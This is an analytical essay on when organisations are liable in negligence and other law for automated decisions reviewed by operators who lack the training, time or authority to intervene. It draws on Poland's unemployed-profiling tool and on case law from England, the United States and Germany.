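# Organisational liability for automated decisions when human operators lack the training, time or authority to intervene

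## What sham oversight is and how an organisation can be held liable for it

An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about a person or situation, or produces a score, flag or recommendation that someone uses to make one. Job centres, insurers, banks and police forces use such systems, and often assign an employee, the operator, to check the output. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its own work, as distinct from the developer that built it. Oversight is a sham when the operator formally reviews decisions but lacks the training, time, information or authority to change them. The legal question is whether the deployer is liable when someone loses a benefit or is injured because of an error the review was meant to catch. Few courts have yet decided that question in negligence, the law that makes people pay for harm they cause by taking too little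 care. Much of what is known about sham oversight comes instead from the records of agencies that practised it. A Polish scheme for sorting the unemployed is among the best documented examples.

### Poland's profiling of the unemployed

Between 2014 and 2019 Poland's public job centres used a scoring tool to place each unemployed person in one of three "profiles of assistance", which determined the programmes the person could apply for. *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, by the sociologists Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, describes how a counsellor interviewed each person to complete a 24-item questionnaire. The software filled in eight items from the office's records, including age, sex, education and length of unemployment. The counsellor chose the remaining answers from fixed lists, which the ministry advised counsellors to hide from the person. The software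 calculated the profile from the points attached to each answer, and nobody could appeal against the result. People in the second profile had the widest choice of programmes. Those in the third, about a third of the unemployed, could use none of the regular programmes, and job centres hardly ever ran the optional ones meant for them.

As a safeguard, counsellors could change the result. Ministry statistics cited by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska put the override rate, the share of a system's outputs that operators change or reject, at 0.58 per cent, although roughly half of the counsellors had used the option at least once. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska (2021) report in *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* ("Are the algorithms misleading?") that counsellors accepted 99.4 per cent of results in the tool's first half-year. They think corrections probably became more frequent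 afterwards, but the rate stayed below 4 per cent.

A low override rate is weak evidence by itself, since operators have no reason to correct a tool that is right. A 2019 survey by Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues is more informative, because it asked staff at 190 job centres what they did when a result seemed wrong to them. Nine per cent never corrected it and another 24 per cent usually did not, so a third of respondents generally let stand a categorisation they disbelieved. Another 58 per cent said they always or mostly corrected such results, which is hard to reconcile with the official rate unless they seldom disagreed with the tool or remembered correcting it more often than they had.

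Some disagreement may also never have reached the statistics. The questionnaire had no box for homelessness, for instance, so one counsellor would tick "too much competition" or "lack of job-seeking skills", depending on what she thought the real obstacle was. An operator who chooses the inputs has some influence over the output without overriding it. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) later found, in *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer*, that staff were critical of the algorithm but still reluctant to contradict it. They attributed the reluctance to policy and to how the offices were organised, and also found that counsellors quietly worked around the tool without openly correcting it.

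### Training, time, information and authority

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data, also discusses the Polish case in its report *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The report attributes the counsellors' passivity to excessive workloads, insufficient training, unclear guidelines, managers who discouraged overrides and outputs that were hard to assess. It helps to consider these failings separately.

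Time is the easiest to measure. In 2014 there were on average 234 unemployed people per counsellor. According to ministry figures, the average profiling interview in December of that year lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds a question. In 2015 more than two thirds of interviews took four minutes or less. One understaffed office processed 60 to 70 people a day. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska observe that some of the questions can hardly have been asked at all.

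Staff were poorly trained in the areas that mattered. The ministry issued a handbook, but staff had no uniform guidelines on how to conduct the interview or what to do when an answer was missing from the list. Of those surveyed in 2019, 61 per cent had met a missing answer in at least half of their cases. The handbook told counsellors that they could change a profile when they sensed a discrepancy between a person's attitude and his answers, but this advice was about catching insincere job-seekers and did not help counsellors recognise a mistaken score.

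The counsellors also lacked the information to recognise one, and more time at the desk would not have provided it. Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues could examine the model because the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish watchdog group, had won access to it in court in 2016. They found that its makers had built it like an intelligence test, which infers a hidden trait from observable answers. Applied to the unemployed, this design implies that a hidden "distance from the labour market" causes a person's age and place of residence, which is absurd. The makers also ignored measurement error, so a borderline score produced as firm a category as a clear one.

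Staff had formal authority to override the software, but each override required a typed justification, and the software displayed a warning that it recorded every change. The ministry could inspect those changes. According to the EDPS, some local managers prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. The ministry knew that staff were avoiding overrides and eventually added a menu of ready-made justifications to make overrides easier.

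A deployer can fix one of these shortages and still not have effective oversight. A well-trained specialist with full authority but only 20 seconds to review a decision cannot properly check it. The EDPS, following a framework by Sterz and colleagues (2024), also counts the operator's intentions among the conditions of effective oversight, since a reviewer working to a volume target may be able to intervene but not want to. Liability analysis hardly needs to treat intentions separately where the deployer set the target, because the deployer has then taken away the reviewer's time to check or freedom to act on the result.

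Sham oversight differs from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, which can affect even an operator who has enough time and the full backing of management. The Polish counsellors, by contrast, were often sceptical but gave way anyway. In practice the two are hard to tell apart from outside. The EDPS cites an external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, which found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95 per cent of cases. That figure is compatible with a good tool, credulous officers, or officers who had no real choice. The distinction matters in law because a deployer may try to present automation bias as the operator's personal lapse, whereas the deployer is plainly responsible for caseloads and override rules. That defence is weakened because the bias is well known, which gives the deployer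 reason to design the work with it in mind. The EDPS recommends that where operators rely heavily on a system's suggestions, the deployer should treat the system as if it were deciding alone.

The report expressly offers no legal interpretation. A claimant could cite it to show what a careful deployer should have known by late 2025, but it does not settle what the law required.

### Why a nominal check can be worse than none

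A hurried reviewer may be worse than no reviewer, because developers and managers who expect the operator to catch a system's faults may test it less thoroughly before release. The EDPS warns of flawed algorithms running under a "veneer of human control". This is a claim about incentives, and the report does not measure how often this reduces testing.

In a documented case from Poland, the ministry relied on staff behaviour as evidence that its tool worked. A test of this kind needs validation, meaning evidence that it measures what its makers say it measures, but the ministry's statistical reports contain no such study. The ministry treated the tool as sound because it had not provoked "mass opposition" among job-centre staff. It also proposed to treat corrections by staff as the sign of a wrong result, and corrections were rare. Yet, as Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues point out, the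 ministry acknowledged in the same documents that staff avoided making corrections. The presence of counsellors in the process therefore let the ministry cite a lack of objections from people who could not easily object, in place of the one study that might have exposed the fault.

A nominal reviewer can also change which legal protections apply to a decision. Some protections in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, cover only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) argues that a deployer can therefore avoid those protections by pointing to a human whose actual contribution nobody has examined. It also argues that the AI Liability Directive, a proposed EU law on compensation that the European Commission has since withdrawn, gave deployers an incentive to claim human involvement because it excluded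 systems in which a human played a role. Some courts have refused to let deployers avoid the GDPR's protections in this way.

Green (2022) takes the most radical position, arguing that policies requiring human oversight let government agencies adopt flawed algorithms and then avoid accountability for the harm. He proposes that, before adopting an algorithm, an agency should justify using it at all, with empirical evidence that the proposed form of oversight works, and submit that justification to democratic review. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* proposes keeping the human reviewer but continuously assessing whether the review is effective.

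Some weak checks may still do more good than harm. Half of the Polish counsellors overrode the tool at some point, and even 0.58 per cent of a large unemployed population is many people who escaped a wrong category. A nominal check is worse than none only if it leads others to drop safeguards that would have caught more errors than the operator does. That seems likely in the Polish case, where the missing safeguard was validation of the entire tool, but it has to be argued separately for each system.

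### The legal routes to the organisation

Nobody can sue for "sham oversight" under that name, because the term is a description rather than a cause of action (a set of facts for which the law grants a remedy). The closest equivalent in legislation is a standard of meaningful human involvement, worded differently in different laws, which separates a real human decision from a rubber stamp. Otherwise, a claimant has to fit the facts into an existing legal category. The categories below come from common-law countries such as England, the United States and Australia. Civil-law countries such as Poland reach some of the same results through their codes.

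A person harmed by the decision can sue the organisation for damages in negligence. The claimant must prove that the organisation owed a duty of care and broke it, and that the breach caused a loss of a kind the law compensates. A claim that management understaffed the review team or failed to train it is one of direct liability, which means the organisation answers for its own failure and the claimant need not show that any individual operator behaved badly. The claimant must also identify the right organisation to sue. In Poland, for example, the job centres that employed the counsellors belonged to local government, while the national ministry had designed the tool and its on-screen warning.

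Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for a wrong that an employee commits in the course of the job, even if the employer was not at fault. The injured person can claim the same damages as in a direct claim against the employer. Vicarious liability works well when an operator had the means to check a decision and did not bother. It fits sham oversight badly because it depends on a wrong by the operator, and an operator who had only five minutes and did everything possible in that time may have committed none. Claimants therefore need direct liability, which rests on the employer's own fault, more when the conditions of review are worse.

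A claimant can sue for breach of statutory duty where legislation imposes a specific obligation and lets private parties enforce it. Many statutes instead leave enforcement to a public authority. Under the GDPR, however, a person who suffers damage from an infringement, including non-material damage such as distress, can claim compensation from the organisation responsible. This route appeals to claimants because the statute defines the duty, so they can spend less effort showing what a reasonable organisation would have done.

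Regulators can impose fines and can often order an organisation to change or stop what it is doing. An affected person may complain to the regulator but does not control the case and receives none of any fine. However, a regulator can generally act on the arrangement as a whole without proof that it injured a particular individual. This makes regulatory action useful when a defect causes small harms to thousands of people, few of whom would ever sue.

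People who already have a relationship with the deployer can bring contract and fiduciary claims. If an insurer promised that a doctor would review each claim and broke that promise, a policyholder can sue and recover the benefit due or its value. A fiduciary, such as the administrator of an American employee benefit plan, must by law act loyally and prudently in another's interest. Plan members can sue over a breach of this duty, although the law governing these plans restricts the remedies. Both kinds of claim depend on what the organisation undertook to do, which may be much more than take ordinary care.

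Judicial review is available only against public bodies, or private ones exercising public functions. A person with a sufficient interest asks a court to rule that a decision was unlawful, for example because the official gave up a discretion that the statute required them to exercise. If the claim succeeds, the court usually quashes the decision and the body has to take it again, perhaps with the same outcome. Courts rarely award damages. *Addressing Disconnection* (Huggins, 2021) notes that Australian courts have emphasised a human mental process as a criterion of a valid decision. An output that no official considered may fail that test, but it is less clear whether a 20-second glance would.

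Public law ended the Polish scheme. After the administrative court forced the ministry to disclose the algorithm, the Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the profiling rules in 2018, and AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reported that the government had decided to scrap the system by December 2019. Neither case was a claim for compensation. The Tribunal objected on procedural grounds, because the list of personal data that the tool could use was in a ministerial regulation when the constitution required a statute. It did not base its ruling on the counsellors' workload.

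## How negligence law judges an organisation that under-resources its operators

Proving that a scheme was unlawful, as in Poland, is not enough to win damages in negligence. The claimant must first show that the organisation owed them a duty of care and breached it. People are not liable for every careless act that hurts a stranger, and even an organisation that owes a duty has to take only the care that a reasonable organisation would. The leading cases on both points concern railways, barges, mines and hospitals. Courts have hardly begun to apply them to people who check software, so much of the law for deployers still depends on analogy.

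### When a deployer owes a duty of care

An organisation that already owes someone a duty of care keeps that duty when it buys an automated system. A hospital owes care to its patients, and a solicitor to clients, whatever tools they use. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), a government-backed group of lawyers, explains how English private law applies to new technology. A&O Shearman's *AI liability* reports the UKJT's view that a radiologist reading a scan, for example, owes the patient a duty with or without software.

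Public agencies are harder to sue. When a statute tells an agency to investigate or decide something, courts often treat the duty as owed to the public at large, so individuals cannot sue in negligence for its breach. The Kansas Court of Appeals took this view of a welfare department's duty to investigate reports of child abuse in *Roe v. Kansas Dept. of SRS* (2003), but accepted that the department could take on a duty to an individual through an affirmative act or agreement. The UK Supreme Court held similarly in *Poole Borough Council v GN* (2019) that a council does not owe children a duty of care merely because it exercises statutory powers over their welfare, though it may owe one if it assumes responsibility for them. A person whom a job centre put in the wrong category would need to show that it had assumed responsibility for them. Even then, courts protect people against physical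 injury much more readily than against lost income.

### Promised human review as an undertaking

The common law imposes no general duty to protect strangers, but anyone who begins to protect them must do it carefully. American courts usually take this rule from the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of the law. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes the Restatement, which is binding only in states whose courts have adopted it.

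Section 323 covers a service that the defendant provides directly to the person who needs protecting. Under the rule stated by the Kansas courts in *Cunningham v. Braum's Ice Cream*, the provider is liable for physical harm if its carelessness increased the risk, or if the person came to harm by relying on the service. Section 324A covers a service provided to one party for the protection of another, and also makes the provider liable if it took over a duty that its client owed to the injured person. That ground could apply to an outside company that a hospital hires to review its software's recommendations. California has also adopted section 324A, according to Advocate Magazine's *Absent a special relationship between plaintiff and defendant*. The Institute has since replaced both sections in its Third Restatement, as *Reshaping the Traditional Limits of Affirmative Duties* (2011) records,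 but courts that adopted the older wording can still use it.

These rules can apply without a signed agreement. In *Roe*, the Kansas Court of Appeals accepted that an undertaking may be implied, and that the duty extends only as far as the undertaking. A deployer that promised to spot-check just one decision in a hundred would owe a duty only to do those checks competently.

The Sixth Circuit's *Erie R. Co. v. Stewart* (1930) offers a close analogy to a promise of human review. A railway had long kept a watchman at a road crossing, but he failed to warn a traveller of a train. The court reasoned that the railway had set its own standard of care and led travellers to rely on it, so it could not deny the duty or end the practice without taking reasonable care to warn people. An insurer that tells its members a doctor reviews every refusal, and then cuts the review to a few seconds, has likewise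 withdrawn a safeguard while appearing to keep it. However, the analogy requires a claimant who knew of the promise. Casebriefs, a publisher of case summaries for law students, notes the court's concession that the watchman's absence would probably not be negligence as a matter of law towards a traveller who had never heard of him. A person who learns only during the lawsuit that a human was supposed to check the decision therefore has a weaker claim.

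The deployer could also argue that it installed reviewers to satisfy a regulator or to collect statistics. An undertaking under section 324A cannot be purely for the defendant's own purposes, and the Kansas courts have required evidence that the defendant did more than act, by assuming an obligation or intending to benefit someone else. Goldenfein's *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM* would support this argument, because it describes oversight as a managerial instrument that organisations use to balance compliance, efficiency and the distribution of liability. But the defence is awkward to run in public, because the deployer has to tell the court that its human review was never meant to protect the people under review. It is also hard to reconcile with a customer leaflet that presents the review as a safeguard.

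The limit to physical harm matters more, because it excludes most disputes over loans, jobs and welfare payments and leaves mainly medicine, transport, policing and child protection. A claimant who did not rely on the promise must also show that the careless review increased the risk, and the baseline for measuring that increase is contested. In *Patentas v. United States* (1982) the Third Circuit, another federal appeals court, asked whether the defendant had exposed people to more danger than existed before it stepped in. By that measure, a useless review increases the risk only if it took the place of something better, such as the validation study that Poland's ministry never carried out. A promise of human review can therefore be an undertaking in American law, but chiefly where the claimant relied on it and suffered bodily injury. In England, an assumption of responsibility can sometimes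 support a claim for financial loss as well.

### Breach and the cost of a proper check

Once a duty exists, a court asks what a reasonable organisation would have done. The best-known American formula for answering that question comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (2d Cir. 1947), a case about a missing attendant. In January 1944, men from a tug adjusted the mooring lines of six barges in New York Harbor, and the barges broke loose shortly afterwards. One of them, the *Anna C*, drifted against a tanker, whose propeller made a hole in her hull. Tugs with pumps were close by and could have kept her afloat, but the bargee employed to look after her had gone ashore the previous evening and nobody noticed the leak. Judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner should bear part of the loss for leaving her unattended.

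Hand reviewed the earlier cases and found no general rule. The owner's duty, he reasoned, depends on the probability of an accident (P), the gravity of the resulting injury (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who omits a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L.

The court thought it fair to require a bargee on board during working hours because barges were constantly moving in and out during the short January days. It said that "the barge must not be the bargee's prison", and so left open whether the owner also needed one on board at night.

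The court did not blame the owner for the breakaway, because nothing suggested that the tug's men would have listened if the bargee had been there to protest about the lines. His presence would have been a useful precaution only because he could have found the leak and called for help. Likewise, a deployer takes no precaution by paying operators whose objections its managers ignore.

Applied to staffing, the formula needs a small refinement that economists of law usually make. Extra reviewers never remove the whole risk, so the saving to compare with their cost is the reduction they bring about. If better resourcing would lower the probability of harm from P₀ to P₁, the deployer should provide it when

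B < (P₀ − P₁) × L.

A claimant has to name a particular improvement, such as ten more minutes per file or the power to suspend a decision, and give some evidence that it would catch errors. The cost of the improvement should be compared with the harm it would prevent across every decision the extra staff would review, since a reviewer's salary that seems excessive for preventing one wrongful refusal may be small compared with the harm from several thousand. English judges weigh the likelihood and gravity of harm against the cost of precautions in much the same way, without stating a formula.

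An organisation may reply that all its competitors review decisions just as quickly. Hand (1932) dealt with that defence in *The T.J. Hooper*, fifteen years before *Carroll Towing*. Two tugs towing coal barges missed a forecast of bad weather because their radio sets were not working, and each lost a barge in the gale. The sets belonged to the tugs' masters, and the owner had neither supplied nor inspected them. Only one line in the trade routinely equipped its tugs with radios. Hand still held the tugs liable. He wrote that common practice is usually reasonable, but that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" and courts must in the end decide what care requires.

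A claimant could use that case against a deployer that leaves its operators to work out for themselves how a system fails. Evidence that one competitor had a properly staffed review would help a good deal, because it would show that the precaution was available and affordable. However, lawyers sometimes forget that Hand found no settled custom about radios, only an uneven practice. His remark that even universal neglect of a precaution would be no excuse therefore went further than the case required.

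English courts defer more to professional defendants. Under the *Bolam* test, a clinician is not negligent if a responsible body of professional opinion would support what the clinician did, provided that opinion withstands logical analysis. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) predicts that the test will stay central when clinicians use AI. The test is better suited to judging how a radiologist reads an image than to judging a manager's decision about how many images the radiologist must read in an hour. That decision is about money and throughput, on which other radiologists have no special authority.

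### Whether effective oversight costs too much to require

Hand's formula would seem to excuse the deployer if nobody could check a system's output properly at any price. Htin, a lawyer specialising in AI governance, starts from this problem in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, an article in the online Digest of the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*. Htin imagines a hospital using software that finds tumours from pixel patterns invisible to the human eye. A doctor told to verify the result cannot do so, and B, the burden of checking, "effectively approaches infinity". Either the formula then breaks down, or the hospital escapes liability because there was no affordable precaution it failed to take.

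Htin proposes that courts redefine the burden as a set of steps they can verify. A deployer would be negligent if it put a person in the loop without designing the work around human abilities. The article's examples of such design include making a judge record reasons before seeing a risk score, showing a loan officer when the model is outside the range of its training data, and drilling hospital staff to recognise the software's failures. Developers would have to prove that their systems were robust, and developers and deployers would both monitor failures after release. Htin does not claim that courts already require these steps.

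Other precautions weaken the argument about an infinite burden, which considers only one. A hospital that cannot verify an image by eye can test the software on old scans with known outcomes, order a biopsy before surgery, confine the tool to cases where a false alarm does little damage, or decline to use it. Each option imposes a finite burden, which a court can weigh against the harm the option would prevent. Declining may carry legal risk too, since according to Clyde & Co, the UKJT thinks a radiologist could be negligent for *not* using an effective system. The impossibility of checking therefore does not settle whether the hospital was negligent.

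Htin also fails to separate the burdens on different people, defining B as the effort required of "the human operator, the deployer or the developer". The difference is crucial when review is under-resourced, because a clerk allowed 20 seconds per file cannot choose to take more care, while the employer can provide another minute for a minute's wages. Most sham oversight is of this ordinary kind. Many of the Polish counsellors, who were not looking for invisible patterns in pixels, would have improved their reviews with time to ask the questions and guidance on what to do when no answer fitted.

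The article claims too much in the other direction when it says that a deployer that skips the design steps to save money has committed a "mathematically evident" breach once serious harm occurs. Even when the precaution is cheap and the loss is grave, breach also depends on the probability of harm and how much the precaution would reduce it. Hand himself was diffident about the algebra. He wrote in *Carroll Towing* that it would "possibly" bring the idea into relief, and he had remarked in *Conway v. O'Brien* (1940) that such factors are practically impossible to quantify. Htin's suggestion that compliance with any widely recognised technical standard should count as initial evidence of reasonable care has a related problem. Under *The T.J. Hooper* an industry may never set its own test, and an organisation can complete an oversight checklist with as little care as it reviews its files.

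A claimant can still use part of the framework. Training staff to recognise system failures is a specific precaution with a known cost, and Htin points out that American railway regulations already require staff to learn the limits of automated train control. Without adopting the whole framework, a court can ask why a deployer with comparable risks did nothing similar.

### Liability for the system of work

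Vicarious liability depends on a wrong by an employee. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) reports the UKJT's reasoning that an AI has no legal personality and so cannot be liable, which means nobody can be vicariously liable for it. An employer can be vicariously liable for an employee who uses an AI tool carelessly, but not where the tool was wrong and the employee did everything the job allowed.

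The House of Lords filled a comparable gap in *Wilsons and Clyde Coal v English* (1937). Haulage machinery crushed a miner as he was leaving the pit at the end of his shift. The company argued that it had met its obligations by appointing a qualified manager to run the technical side of the mine. Under a rule since abolished, an employee could not hold an employer vicariously liable for a fellow worker's negligence, so the miner had to show that the company itself was at fault. The Lords held that an employer has a personal duty to take reasonable care to provide competent staff, adequate equipment and a safe system of work with effective supervision, and that it remains responsible when it delegates the task. The duty protects employees, so an operator injured by the work could rely on it directly, while a person affected by a decision can use it only by analogy.

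In *Darling v. Charleston Community Memorial Hospital* (1965), a college footballer with a broken leg was put in a plaster cast that cut off his circulation, and surgeons eventually had to amputate the leg below the knee. The Supreme Court of Illinois upheld a verdict against the hospital itself. It held that the jury could properly have found that the hospital had too few trained nurses able to recognise the developing gangrene, or that it failed to require a consultation or review of the treatment. The court added that the nurses should have told the hospital authorities if the doctor did nothing. The hospital's own duty of care therefore covered staff training, staff numbers and a route for escalation. The court also let the jury consider the hospital's bylaws and outside accreditation standards as evidence of proper care, without treating them as conclusive. A deployer's internal manual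 on human review could be used as evidence in the same way.

In *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1986), two of the three judges in the English Court of Appeal saw no reason in principle why a health authority should not be directly liable if it failed to provide doctors with enough skill and experience. A junior doctor treating a premature baby had put a catheter into a vein instead of an artery, so the monitor gave false readings of the oxygen in the blood. A more senior registrar failed to notice the mistake. Staff relied on the readings and gave too much oxygen, and the baby lost most of his sight. The majority decided the case on the registrar's negligence, for which the authority was vicariously liable, so the remarks about direct liability were not necessary to the result. The House of Lords later ordered a retrial on causation.

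*Wilsher* complicates the usual contrast between vicarious and direct liability. The majority held the doctors to the standard of the post they filled, whatever their experience. On that approach, an untrained operator can be negligent for missing what a trained one would have noticed, and the employer is vicariously liable even though it failed to provide the training. Lack of time is different, because Lord Justice Mustill said that courts should be slow to find negligence when circumstances force a person to do too many things at once. He had emergencies in mind, but an operator with 70 files to clear by the evening could make the same argument. An operator without authority has an even stronger defence. The court cleared the junior doctor because he had asked the registrar to check his work, and an operator who reports a doubtful result to a manager and hears nothing back has done much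 the same. When operators lack time or authority, the fault lies with whoever arranged the work, and the organisation can be directly liable without a finding that the operator was negligent.

Sir Nicolas Browne-Wilkinson, one of the two judges who favoured direct liability, warned that courts should not find doctors personally at fault when they were not really to blame, merely to avoid asking whether the hospital was properly run. He also recognised that a public hospital might say it could not afford experienced staff, and he doubted whether courts were the right place to judge its budget. A job centre or a police force could raise the same argument. That argument gives little protection to a company that cut its review team to increase its profit, or to any deployer that could have processed fewer cases with the staff it had. In the United States, federal agencies have a further defence,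 because the Federal Tort Claims Act excludes claims based on policy judgements, which can include how to allocate scarce staff.

Many American states will not hold an employer liable for negligent training or supervision unless an employee committed an underlying wrong, so the claimant must still prove an employee's fault, which direct liability was supposed to make unnecessary. *Darling* offers a way round this by treating inadequate staffing as the hospital's own breach. But American courts have developed that doctrine mainly for hospitals, and a claimant would have to persuade a court to extend it to a bank or an employer.

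### The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's statement

The nearest thing to official guidance on these questions in England is the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT)'s legal statement on harm caused by AI. Henderson Chambers' *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce launches consultation on liability for AI harms* (2026) reports that consultation on a draft began on 15 January 2026. Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026) reports that the UKJT, chaired by Sir Geoffrey Vos, the Master of the Rolls and one of England's most senior judges, published the final version on 7 July 2026. The statement does not bind any court, but it may still carry weight, since the UKJT says that English judges have directly adopted its earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts.

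The UKJT says a court will probably find professionals negligent if they do not check what an AI system produces, according to passages quoted in Legal Futures' *Lawyers "could be negligent" for failing to use AI*. It adds that oversight may mean identifying and addressing the risk of errors and biases, and that professionals should also make sure someone has tested the system sufficiently for the task. Clyde & Co explains that a user's poor understanding of a tool would support an argument that the user could not have exercised reasonable care.

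These passages describe a solicitor or consultant who can decide how long to spend on a document, so they are an awkward fit for a claims handler working to a quota. Read literally, they would make the handler's inadequate training evidence of the handler's own negligence. That would repeat the *Wilsher* result, in which the injured person recovers from the employer but the court finds the wrong party at fault. Clyde & Co does address the organisation's role, advising healthcare providers to train users before deployment and to preserve evidence of training, validation and the oversight actually applied. The firm also notes that a patient may recover nothing from a clinician who reasonably relied on a tool that turned out to be wrong. A direct claim against the hospital would help that patient only if the hospital had been careless in choosing the tool or organising its use.

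The final statement adds a discussion of non-delegable duties, under which an organisation remains responsible for a task even when it delegates the task to someone else. A National Health Service (NHS) trust that uses a developer's diagnostic tool could be liable to a patient for a fault in the tool even if, in A&O Shearman's summary, the trust took all reasonable steps. The trust would then have to seek a contribution from the developer. If that is right, the patient need not prove anything about staffing or training. But this may overstate patients' protection. *New tech, old law part 2* (Bishop and Richards-Gaskin, 2026) traces the doctrine to the Supreme Court's decision in *Woodland v Essex County Council* (2013), and describes it as making one party liable for the negligence of another to whom it outsourced an integral function. That description does not obviously cover a defect that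 arose without anyone's negligence. The paper also stresses that such duties are rare. Prisons, care homes and schools may owe them, but it would be hard to bring a lender or an employer screening job applicants within the doctrine.

### Organisational fault in German law

German law relies less on the distinction between direct and vicarious liability, because outside contract an employer is liable only for its own fault. Section 831 of the Civil Code presumes that fault when an employee unlawfully injures someone in the course of the work. The employee need not have been careless, so a deployer cannot escape liability by proving that a hurried operator did as well as anyone could. It must prove that it took proper care itself, or that the damage would have happened anyway.

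In *Enterprise Liability for Human-AI-Decisions*, Mayrhofer (2025) explains that this care requires an organisation to properly select, instruct and supervise its staff and, in principle, its AI systems. It must also coordinate how the two work together. The Federal Court of Justice limits the duty to measures that are "possible" and "reasonable". Mayrhofer proposes to interpret "possible" using research on how people over-rely and under-rely on machines, and "reasonable" using economic considerations close to Hand's. The duty to coordinate is the most useful of these for addressing sham oversight, because it would allow a court to find fault in a deployer that had trained its operators and tested its software but had never arranged for the operators to question the software's output.

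## Causation, recoverable loss and the operator who takes the blame

A deployer that breaches its duty of care by giving its reviewers too little time or training is liable only if the claimant proves that the breach caused the loss. Courts normally apply a but-for test, under which a breach caused the harm only if the harm would not have happened without it. In a case of sham oversight, the claimant has to show that an operator with proper training, time and authority would have caught the error and changed the decision.

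The English case of *Barnett v Chelsea and Kensington Hospital* (1969) shows that a claim can fail on causation even when the carelessness is plain. A night watchman went to a casualty department vomiting after drinking tea that contained arsenic. The doctor on duty sent him home without examining him, and he died. The judge found the doctor negligent but dismissed the widow's claim, because the hospital could not have diagnosed and treated the poisoning in time. A deployer whose operator never opened the file can likewise argue that opening it would not have changed the outcome.

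### What a proper review would have found

In the House of Lords' *Gregg v. Scott* (2005), Lord Nicholls said that courts generally decide what would have happened in the past on an all-or-nothing basis. If a proper review would probably have caught the error, the claimant recovers in full, and otherwise recovers nothing. Claimants must meet this standard when the outcome depends on what an operator employed by the deployer would have done, because Lord Hoffmann said it applies to the conduct of the defendant's own people.

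Averages alone will rarely be enough. Suppose under-resourced operators catch a share q₀ of the system's errors, and properly resourced ones would catch those and more, a share q₁ in all. Of the errors that slipped through, a proper review would have caught the fraction

(q₁ − q₀) / (1 − q₀).

A claimant with no other evidence must show that a proper review would have caught more than half of the errors that the existing review missed. If the existing review catches almost nothing, a proper one must catch more than half of all errors. A deployer could prevent many injuries by raising detection from almost nothing to 40 per cent, yet no individual victim could prove causation from those figures.

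Claimants can often offer better evidence than averages, however. Lord Nicholls observed that courts rely on statistics in cancer cases because nobody can know how a particular patient would have responded to earlier treatment. When a solicitor misses a deadline, by contrast, the court can examine the lost lawsuit and judge its prospects. An automated decision is more like the lawsuit, since the deployer usually still has the file. A trained reviewer can decide the case again, preferably with the file mixed in among others so that the reviewer does not know which one is in dispute. This second review would probably expose a mistake such as matching the claimant to someone else's medical record.

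The missing resource must also be one that would have helped the operator catch or correct the error. Longer interviews in the Polish job centres, for example, could not have revealed that the scoring model was unsound.

*Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1998) limits a deployer's ability to argue that a manager would have blocked the correction even if the operator had spotted the error. A hospital doctor failed to attend a child with breathing difficulties, and said she would not have put a tube into his airway even if she had come. The House of Lords held that the claimant could prove causation by showing either that she would have inserted the tube or that it would have been negligent not to. The claim failed because a responsible body of doctors would also not have inserted it, but the rule stops a defendant from relying on a second, hypothetical breach of duty. A deployer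 therefore cannot escape liability by saying that its managers would have wrongly rejected a correction, though it can still rely on errors that a reasonably careful operator would also have missed.

### If people oversee machines badly anyway

Experiments suggest that even trained people with enough time miss many of a machine's errors. A deployer that failed to provide training and time can use that research to argue that the operator would have missed the error anyway. *McWilliams v Sir William Arrol* (1962) is a useful precedent for the deployer. A steel erector fell to his death after his employer failed to provide a safety belt, but his widow lost her claim because the evidence showed that he would probably not have worn one.

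Mayrhofer gives another reason to doubt the value of review. If a person and an AI system judge in much the same way, helping the person to exercise independent judgement will do little to reduce the probability of harm. This argument may undermine a finding of breach as well as causation, because Hand's formula does not require a deployer to take a precaution that achieves little.

But evidence that people do badly at one kind of review does not show that they do badly at every kind. Mayrhofer discusses research in which doctors seemed more willing to disregard wrong advice if they had already made their own assessment, so the order of the work may matter as much as the time allowed for it. A claimant can choose which precaution to argue the deployer should have taken, and should choose one supported by evidence. General findings about human inattention are also weak evidence that an operator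 would have missed a glaring error.

The defence also concedes that the safeguard did not work. The claimant can reply that the breach then lay in using the system at all, because its safety case (the argument and evidence that it was safe enough for the job) depended on human review. The but-for question then becomes what would have happened if the deployer had tested the system properly, restricted it or kept it out of use, rather than what a better operator would have noticed.

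Similarly, under the American Third Restatement on products liability, a manufacturer that can reasonably design out a danger should not rely on a warning instead, partly because users may be inattentive. The rule governs product design, so a court would have to extend that reasoning to cover an organisation that only uses a product.

Causation can be hard to prove because a human official might have made the same mistake without the system. Mayrhofer cites a distinction between errors that only machines make, errors that only people make and errors that both make. A claimant harmed by an error that only machines make can easily show that it would not have happened without the machine, but a claimant harmed by an error that both make may be unable to. Breach can also be harder to prove, since using the system may be reasonable even with no reviewer if it makes far fewer serious errors than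 the staff it replaced.

Much therefore depends on what the deployer knew about the system's accuracy without human help. Good validation evidence would answer the claimant's reply. Without it, the deployer's position is weak because it must defend the system by pointing to its reviewers while denying that they could have helped. That seems the better view, but the courts have not settled it, so a claimant should plead both breaches in the alternative.

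### Contributing to a harm that builds up

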